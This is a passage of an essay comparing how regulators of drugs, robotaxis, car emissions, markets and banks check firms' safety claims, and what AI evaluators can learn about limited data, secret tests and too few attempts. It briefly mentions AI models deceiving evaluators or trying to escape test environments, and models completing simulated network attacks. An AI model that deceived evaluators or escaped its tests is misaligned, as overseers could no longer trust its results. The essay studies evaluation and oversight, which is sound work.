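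A danger that the developer never thought to test for is harder to catch, because re-analysis cannot find an outcome that nobody recorded. Drug trials reduce this risk by recording every medical problem, including those with no obvious connection to the drug, so that a reviewer can notice a pattern the sponsor did not expect. Full transcripts could do the same for AI. An evaluator could search them for deception or attempts to escape the test environment, even if the developer had been measuring only programming skill. But the transcripts cover only the tasks that the developer chose to set. Richardson-Merrell had not properly studied its drug's effects in pregnancy, and Kelsey knew enough to ask about them. An evaluator that relies on developers' tests needs people who can notice what was not tested, and enough data and computing power of its own to test it.

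## Automated vehicles, where the firm holds the data

No federal agency in the United States has to approve a driverless taxi's software before the taxi carries passengers, whereas a drug company needs permission before it sells a drug. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well the software drives. Some states, including California, require permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts after vehicles are in use, by investigating possible defects and ordering recalls. By then the best evidence of how safely the vehicles drive is their record on the road, and the company that operates them holds nearly all of it.

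### The miles needed to show a low death rate

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly *e*^(−*Fn*) when *F* is tiny. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, a tester needs a clean record so long that a fleet with rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

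*e*^(−*Fn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05)/*F* ≈ 3/*F*.

Showing with 95% confidence that automated vehicles kill no more people per mile than human drivers do would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even at a dollar a mile, the test would cost a public body $275 million, and the company would have replaced the software long before the test ended.

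That requirement assumes no deaths during the test. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, a tester would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%.

In 2016 no fleet was close to these distances. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the successor to that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Earlier in the year it was already driving over 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July. The Chinese company Baidu reported in November 2025 that its robotaxis had driven over 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) with nobody at the wheel.

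Waymo still can't claim the result, because the 275 million miles must include no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death counts because the human death rate includes crashes like that too. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers.

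The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the test, as the researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware. Suppose Waymo made a major change and counted only the next four weeks, or about 16 million miles. If nobody died, it could rule out only death rates at least 17 times the human rate.

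Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo drives that far in a week, while a public body with a hundred cars would need two months.

### What companies have to report

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order, which now names 106 manufacturers and operators. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds.

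NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, requires companies to report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

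The 2025 amendments gave companies more time to report crashes and reduced how much they must file. Previously, companies had to report the worst crashes within a day, update reports on a schedule even if they had learned nothing new, and file a monthly report even if they had no crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on 9,574 reports and updates, which is the work of about ten full-time employees across the whole industry.

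Several people who commented on the order wanted independent checks of the reports. NHTSA refused, partly because checking would delay warnings that it wants to receive while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints, and can investigate further.

The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive, so the public can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Suppose company A drives 30 million miles and reports 60 crashes, while company B drives 4 million miles and reports 20. A reports three times as many crashes, but B has the higher rate, with five crashes per million miles compared with A's two. Growth causes the same problem. If A doubles its mileage the next year and reports 90 crashes, its crash rate falls by a quarter even though it reports 50% more crashes.

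NHTSA says that the order is an early warning system for defects, not a scorecard, and that collecting mileage would add to companies' work. The agency can still ask for mileage during an investigation. Reporting it would be little extra work for a robotaxi operator such as Waymo, which already publishes its mileage by city. It would be harder for makers of driver-assistance systems, some of whom can't tell when customers have the system on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that these companies may never hear of some crashes, so a manufacturer whose cars send back more data may appear to have more crashes than its rivals.

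### A small team at a shrinking agency

In February 2025 the Trump administration fired three of the seven people at NHTSA who oversaw the safety of automated vehicles, according to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post report. One fired engineer said very few people in the federal government had understood the technology well enough, and that their number was now "almost nonexistent".

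The firings were part of a layoff of 4% of NHTSA's staff (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). Including buyouts, the agency lost about 10% of its staff (Engadget, *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*). The Department of Government Efficiency, which was associated with Elon Musk, made the cuts while NHTSA was investigating Musk's company Tesla. It isn't clear that anyone deliberately chose the automated-vehicle team, but such an arrangement creates a conflict of interest even if no engineer takes a job at Tesla.

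NHTSA continued to shrink. It had 790 employees at its peak in 2024 and 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). USAFacts reports 545 in May 2026, 31% below the peak. These totals don't show how many people now work on automated driving, but any rebuilding of that team has happened while the agency as a whole lost staff.

The agency has still been active. The law firm Foley & Lardner counted over 30 investigations of all kinds that NHTSA had opened or upgraded since January 2025. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In October NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's "Full Self-Driving" assistance had run red lights or entered the wrong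 lane.

The same month, it began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. By the time Waymo recalled its software in December, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 such cases since the start of the school year. Some happened after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them, so the school district could show that the update had failed without using Waymo's data.

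In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi that the company had put into service in Austin. According to Techdirt, Tesla, unlike Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, had not applied for an exemption from the existing safety standards. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was very frustrated with Tesla.

All of these investigations began after the vehicles were on the road. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that NHTSA is also working on rules for how automated vehicles should behave. Another planned rule, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would start by asking the public how to test automated driving in an objective, repeatable way. The rulemaking may take years. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue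 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late.

### Checking Waymo's figures

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and publishes the results. Its figures through June 2026 cover every crash in which a Waymo vehicle made contact, whoever was at fault, except crashes on freeways or while the vehicle was parked.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
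|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The human figures come from police records and official traffic estimates. Waymo adjusts them because it drives more in some parts of a city than in others. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. That last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

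Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo lets anyone download its mileage in each area and a list of its crashes, including each crash's ID number in NHTSA's database. A researcher can match Waymo's list to NHTSA's records and redo the calculation. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports, which it gets through public records requests, so its own staff don't decide how badly someone was hurt.

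But nobody outside the company can check the mileage with the same data. If Waymo overstated it by 25%, all its crash rates would look 20% lower than they were. That error couldn't explain the whole difference between Waymo's injury rate and that of human drivers, which would require overstating the mileage more than fivefold. For a company whose cars were only slightly safer than human drivers, a small error could change the conclusion.

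The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, has made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. They used different criteria from Waymo's, so the agreement with Waymo's results is reassuring, but they still needed Waymo's mileage and the companies' accounts of the crashes. They also say that reading every description by hand won't be possible as fleets grow.

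Such a study depends on companies letting the public see those descriptions. The Standing General Order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep the descriptions confidential, as Tesla often has. They can ask the same for the software version and for whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

Insurance claims are a better check in one respect, because the people who file them have a strong incentive to report a crash. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates still consider Waymo's data incomplete. For instance, the published rates exclude freeways, and the cities where Waymo mainly operates get little snow.

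Simulation results are much harder to check. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. An outsider can read the study but can't rerun it without Waymo's software, its simulator and its assumptions about what the other driver would have done.

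These assumptions can affect how the public sees a real crash. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation and can demand the car's data to check the braking claim. The estimate for a human driver depends on how quickly Waymo's model assumes a person would react. Waymo published the method in a scientific journal, so other researchers can criticise it, but NHTSA would need its own people and tools to produce a rival estimate.

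Waymo uses simulation and other tests to decide whether new software is ready for the road. Its published crash rates help show whether those decisions were right, but only after the public has shared the road with the software. The FDA can rerun a sponsor's analysis of patient data before a drug goes on sale, but NHTSA does no such check before a software release.

### Cruise and the missing part of a crash

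On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The human driver fled. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

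The car had recorded the whole incident, and many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day, Cruise representatives met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other bodies. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the representatives intended to let officials see the dragging in the full video and did not mention it themselves. Connection problems prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop.

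Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA under the version of the Standing General Order then in force. Its first report, due within a day, and an update ten days later both left out the dragging. Meanwhile, the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

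Cruise soon stopped all driverless operations in the country and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive them. In 2024 the company settled with California's utilities regulator for $112,500 and with NHTSA for $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that avoided a trial.

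These payments come to about $2.1 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The fines were trivial for such a company. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not carry passengers in San Francisco without them.

The regulators here needed the end of a short video, which any official could have understood, and a bigger testing budget would not have helped. If companies had been required to send the complete video and sensor record with every serious crash report, leaving out the dragging would have meant tampering with evidence, not just writing an incomplete description. NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day reports a year on automated driving systems, or 11 per working day. A few people could watch that many short videos,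 though analysing the sensor data would take specialists.

### Volkswagen and the portable test

In the Volkswagen case, outsiders didn't need the company's records. American regulators tested the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired a small team at West Virginia University to find out how diesel cars performed on real roads. Press accounts put the grant at between $50,000 and $70,000.

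The team drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 around California with portable equipment on board that measured their exhaust. They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back. The Jetta gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed when the researchers had them tested on rollers at a California state laboratory.

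The team published its results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and in December it recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The state regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

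Volkswagen's sales were over €200 billion a year, but this gave it no advantage over the researchers. Anyone could get one of its cars and drive it without the company knowing. The law set a limit for a gas that existing equipment could measure, and the equipment didn't have to be very precise to detect a car exceeding that limit fifteenfold. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the equipment was faulty or that no diesel could meet the limit on the road.

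The fault also showed up on ordinary drives. The Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit on nearly every route, whereas human drivers average about 92 million miles per death. And the researchers only had to find a flaw, which costs far less than showing that there is none.

The researchers could not force Volkswagen to explain the problem, and the company disputed it for more than a year. It gave in only when regulators withheld approval for its new cars. The university could supply the evidence cheaply because two agencies with legal power were ready to follow it up.

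An AI evaluator can likewise test a chatbot without the developer's help if the chatbot is on sale. If a model is used only internally, the evaluator depends on the developer for data, as the officials who met Cruise did. Even when a product is on sale, somebody has to think of running the test. Volkswagen began selling the cheating diesels in the United States in 2008, and for about five years regulators kept testing them on rollers rather than on the road.

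## Borrowed tools and secret tests in financial supervision

Researchers needed only portable equipment and a few cars to expose Volkswagen. Financial supervisors usually have a harder job, because trading firms and banks write their own software and keep the most important records. Some supervisors have bought tools from the industry. Others have let banks measure their own risks, or have built their own test and made banks supply the data. These approaches all cost less than matching the industry's spending, but they fail in different ways.

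### Software from a high-speed trader

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took almost five months to publish their report on this "flash crash". They traced it to one firm's automated sale of a huge number of futures, contracts that let traders bet on the stock market as a whole. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the report had not identified, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them.

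The investigators had poor records to work from. The public record of US share trading, known as the consolidated tape, shows completed trades and each exchange's best prices for buying and selling. It leaves out orders at worse prices (Flanagan, *SEC Has MIDAS Touch*, 2014). Suppose the highest bid for a share is $20, and other buyers are waiting to take 50,000 more at prices down to $19. If the other buyers all cancel, the tape shows no change, but the next big sale will push the price well below $19. According to the SEC's *MIDAS* (2024), the tape also omitted most trades of fewer than 100 shares.

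High-speed traders had much better records, because they bought detailed data directly from the exchanges and wrote software to read it. The SEC got its Market Information Data Analytics System, or MIDAS, from one of them, Tradeworx, which according to Markets Media ran a hedge fund and a high-speed trading business. MIDAS was running within about six months after the SEC announced the plan, going by the dates in FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system*.

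MIDAS collects about a billion records a day, each timestamped to the microsecond. SEC analysts can use it to reconstruct all the displayed orders for a stock at any moment, and to study how long orders last and how often traders cancel them. The agency could have written such software itself, but probably not in six months. Tradeworx had also already found many of the mistakes in its software by trading with its own money.

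Tradeworx, the supplier, had an interest in how the SEC viewed high-speed trading, but the SEC can check the software's output against the exchanges' own data. A bigger limitation is that MIDAS doesn't show who placed an order. If a trader places and cancels orders through five brokers, MIDAS shows the orders but not that they came from the same trader. Tradeworx could not sell the SEC that information because no trading firm had it.

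### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012, the SEC ordered the stock exchanges to build a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It follows each order from the customer through the broker to the exchange, including any changes or cancellation, and gives each customer a code so that regulators can connect orders placed through different brokers.

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges then hired Thesys, an affiliate of Tradeworx, which missed the first deadline in November 2017. In early 2019 they replaced Thesys with FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body. The same group of companies had delivered MIDAS in months but failed to deliver the audit trail in two years. MIDAS only had to read data that exchanges were already selling, whereas the audit trail needed brokers of every size to report in a new format, under the direction of competing exchanges.

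The consolidated audit trail had cost over $500 million to build by 2025, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. In 2016 it was expected to cost $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' budget for 2025 was more than four times that, at over $248 million. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at about $156 million.

The industry has fought over who should pay. A 2023 plan divided the cost between exchanges and brokers, but Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade group challenged it in court. A federal court struck the plan down in July 2025 but put the ruling on hold to give the SEC time for a new economic analysis, according to Bloomberg's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's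 trade association, blames the overruns on flaws in how the system is funded and governed.

In March 2026 the SEC approved cuts to the Consolidated Audit Trail worth $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) says the cuts include keeping data for less time and limiting functions that regulators seldom use. In November the SEC proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Congress would fund it, and exchanges and brokers would report directly to the SEC, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

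The SEC had the legal power to demand these records all along, but collecting them was still expensive and slow. Sixteen years after the flash crash, it is still deciding who should own the database. An AI evaluator with the right to developers' records would face a smaller version of this problem. There are only a few leading developers, but each keeps its records in its own way.

### Letting banks measure their own risk

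Banking supervisors have gone further by using the firm's own calculations. A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left if it sold its assets and repaid its debts, so it determines how much the bank can lose before it fails. Most countries base their minimum capital requirements on the Basel rules, which central banks and supervisors negotiate through a committee in Switzerland.

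Under the first version, from 1988, a bank needed capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, with each kind of asset weighted for risk. All loans to ordinary companies had a weight of 100%, so a $100 million loan required $8 million of capital whether the borrower was sound or nearly bankrupt. This gave banks a reason to lend to riskier companies, because those loans earned more interest and required no extra capital.

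The second version, Basel II, let a bank use its own models if its supervisor approved them. The bank estimates the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year (PD), the share of the money it would lose in a default (LGD) and the amount the borrower would owe by then (EAD). The supervisor's formula turns these estimates into a capital requirement:

capital = EAD × LGD × (PD in a very bad year − PD) × adjustment for the length of the loan

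Only one year in a thousand should be worse than the "very bad year". Suppose a bank has lent a company $100 million for two and a half years, puts the chance of default at 1%, and would lose 45% of the loan in a default. The formula raises the chance of default to 14% in a very bad year and multiplies the capital requirement by 1.26 for the length of the loan, so the bank needs about $7.4 million of capital. If the bank puts the chance of default at 0.5%, it needs only $5.6 million, a quarter less.

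A supervisor would struggle to prove which estimate is right. Among 200 such borrowers, the higher estimate implies an average of two defaults a year and the lower implies one, but either number could easily occur in a single year under either estimate.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, looked for bias in records of individual loans in Germany. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so one bank could have some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups and found that banks had systematically underreported risk where they used their own models, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more. An earlier version of the paper put actual default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' estimates.

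For a loan with a stated default risk of 1%, an error of that size would mean a true risk of 1.5–2%. In the example above, the bank should have held $8.4–9.2 million, not $7.4 million. The financial crisis probably made many honest forecasts look too optimistic, but it also hit the loans under fixed weights, so it does not easily explain a difference between the groups. The earlier version also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had told the supervisor.

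The reform also favoured large banks, which could afford to build models and so lower their capital requirements. These banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller rivals. By allowing internal models, the supervisor had saved itself the cost of building its own.

American data on syndicated loans allow an even closer comparison, because several banks share one loan to one borrower and should all report about the same risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. A bank's estimates also tended to fall when its capital did. The pattern was strongest for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to disprove. Low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest on the loans, which suggests that those estimates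 contained less information.

In a 2014 working paper, Plosser and Santos estimated that the differences in default risk could reach one percentage point across a bank's portfolio. That was enough to raise the typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33%, for example from 9% to 12%. The banks closest to trouble gave the least reliable figures. An AI evaluator might likewise expect the least reliable scores from a developer whose model is close to a danger threshold, because a small change in the score matters most there.

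There is still a reasonable case for internal models. Banks know far more than supervisors about their borrowers, and fixed weights can mislead too, as those in the first Basel accord did. Banks' estimates can also differ for reasons other than bias. In 2013 the Basel Committee concluded that real differences between banks' assets could explain up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights. A supervisor that punishes a bank for everything its model reveals may also encourage the bank to build a less informative one.

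Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) review this research and favour simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which sets minimum capital for all assets without using risk weights. In 2017 the Basel Committee chose a compromise. Banks may keep using their models, but the resulting risk-weighted total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. This floor prevents extreme cases but still allows considerable bias. If all of a bank's loans were like the one in the example and had a standard weight of 100%, the bank would need at least $5.8 million of capital for each $100 million it lent, so the floor would reverse only $0.2 million of the $1.8 million reduction it gained by halving its risk estimate.

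### The Federal Reserve's own test

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, also runs a test that does not depend on banks' models. Each year it imagines a severe recession and estimates how much capital each large bank would lose.

Banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans, investments and trading positions. The Fed then sets the path of 28 variables, such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and adds a sudden market shock for banks that trade heavily. It uses the data in its own models to project each bank's income and losses. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a memo by Fed staff, explains how the results have determined each bank's "stress capital buffer" since 2020.

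The buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio from its starting point to its lowest point in the imagined recession, plus a year of planned dividends. Suppose a bank's capital falls in the test from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 9%, and its planned dividends are worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.5%, which it must hold on top of a 4.5% minimum. If its actual capital falls below the total of 8%, the Fed limits what it can pay out in dividends and bonuses.

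Because the Fed applies the same models to every bank, a bank can't reduce its buffer by building a more optimistic model. The Fed also doesn't need as many modellers as all the banks put together. It depends on banks for the data, but the law requires them to supply it, and a false loan balance is easier to catch than an optimistic forecast. However, a mistake in the Fed's models affects every bank.

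In *Bank Stress Testing*, Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2023) investigated whether large banks had captured the test. They found that the biggest trading banks faced the toughest tests, and that political or regulatory connections made no detectable difference. This is encouraging, because the test is complicated and a small change could save a bank billions of dollars.

The study period came before the Fed agreed to publish its models in full. Until 2018 the Fed gave only broad descriptions of them. In 2019 it began to publish some equations and show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it withheld enough detail that banks could not reproduce the models' results.

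### When secrecy works and when it backfires

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) worked out when a regulator should reveal its model. They assumed that a bank that knows the model's mistakes will exploit them.

Suppose a bank would lose 10% of its loans to hotels and 10% of its loans to shipping companies in a recession. The regulator tests the bank with a model that predicts losses of 5% for hotels and 15% for shipping. If the bank can read the model, it will lend only to hotels, and the test will show half its true losses. Otherwise, it has no reason to prefer hotels. If it divides its lending equally, the test will show the correct 10%, because the model's two errors cancel out.

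However, a secret test can also deter banks from making good loans. Suppose a bank would earn $10 million from a loan that would also benefit the economy, but would lose $60 million if the loan made it fail the test. It will lend only if it thinks the chance of failing is below one in six. If it puts the chance at one in four, it will refuse the loan, even if the regulator's model would have passed it.

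The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. If the bank's estimate of the chance falls to one in ten, its expected loss is $6 million and it will lend. But an easier test also lets through some loans that the regulator would rather stop.

Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may therefore still be best, such as when banks have a large appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little harm. If the bank in the example stood to earn $20 million, it would lend despite a one-in-four chance of failing, so secrecy would not restrain it, but telling it that the loan would fail might. If a shortage of capital does little harm, banks can do little harm by gaming the test.

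AI evaluators also keep test sets private to prevent gaming, but excessive caution is a smaller problem for them as long as a bad result carries no penalty.

### The banks' case for publishing the models

Banks object to secrecy mainly because they consider it unfair. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, raising the buffer by half a percentage point means finding another $5 billion of capital or lending less. Under the old system, the bank couldn't repeat the calculation to look for mistakes. US agencies must usually publish a draft of any binding rule and consider public comments, and the banks argued that the Fed's models and scenarios were binding rules in practice.

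In December 2024 the Fed promised more disclosure in a notice headed *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024), but industry groups sued it that month anyway. When the Fed published its detailed proposals in October 2025, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the Fed had made the promise to avoid litigation. She also defended the change on principle, saying in the Federal Reserve (2025) announcement that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny".

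Under the proposals, the Fed would publish the equations and coefficients of every model and invite comments on each year's scenario. It would also seek comments before making any model change that would move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. Aiken and colleagues expect outsiders to find mistakes in the models, banks to plan better, and investors to see each bank's risks more clearly. But they warn of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Fed's models and all miss the same danger. They also warn that fixes to a model could be delayed while that danger grows.

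The Fed's proposed timing would limit gaming. The Fed would release each draft scenario around 15 October but test banks on their holdings as of 30 September, so a bank could not change its loans to suit that year's scenario. The models, however, stay much the same from year to year, so a bank can still shift its lending towards loans whose risks they underestimate.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, opposed the changes. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he argued that public comment on the models would "cause the tests to stagnate". The Fed had just decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments, and Barr took this as proof that the tests were already stagnating.

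An earlier American stress test did stagnate. In 2001 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that finance a large share of US mortgages, published a detailed test of how much capital they needed. It then left the model largely unchanged while house prices soared and lenders relaxed their standards. Both companies were still meeting the test's requirement in early 2008, and that September the government had to take them over. The regulator could have updated the model, but because it was part of a formal rule, changing it would have required another round of public comment.

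In June 2026 the Fed's test projected the smallest total fall in the largest banks' capital since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). The banks might have been healthier or the imagined recession milder, so this result doesn't show that the test had become weaker. On 30 September the Fed adopted the changes to the test by six votes to one, with Barr against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

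From 2028 the Fed will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without altering their overall level, according to Bao (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn. Averaging will make planning easier for banks, but buffers will respond more slowly to new results. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 3% to 5%, the Fed will at first use 4%.

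The Fed could have addressed some of the fairness complaint without publishing everything, such as by letting an independent reviewer check the models in confidence. Barr has suggested separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to use the test to find weaknesses and question banks about them, rather than to set their capital requirements. If a bad result led to an investigation, the bank could respond to the findings before it had to raise capital, so it would have less reason to demand the equations in advance.

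The Fed chose disclosure, so researchers will be able to see whether the fear of gaming was justified. If it was, banks' lending should shift over the next few years towards loans whose risks the published models underestimate. The Fed already collects the loan data needed to detect that shift.

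## What AI evaluators miss with less data and computing power

An AI model can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next, unlike the Fed's models, which produce the same result every time they run on the same figures. An evaluator that has to stop early may therefore report that the AI model can't do something it can.

### Ten attempts or two hundred

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18% for ten attempts and 98% for 200. An evaluator that stops at ten will probably see no break-in, even though an attacker who can run 200 will almost certainly achieve one.

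In 2026 AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack once, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so with slightly worse luck the two bodies would have reported that Kimi K3 could not complete the attack.

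Ten attempts are also too few to compare models. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier one. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

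Repeated attempts by the same model are not fully independent, because each starts with the same instructions, tools and misconceptions. Suppose a tester could set up a model in ten ways, and the model succeeds 20% of the time with one of them and never with the other nine. The average success rate across the ten set-ups is 2%. If the tester picks one set-up at random and uses it for 200 attempts, the chance of seeing any success is only 10%, because nine of the ten set-ups never work. If the tester instead divides the 200 attempts equally among the ten set-ups, the chance is 99%. In this example, the tester needs someone who can think of different set-ups more than a bigger computing budget.

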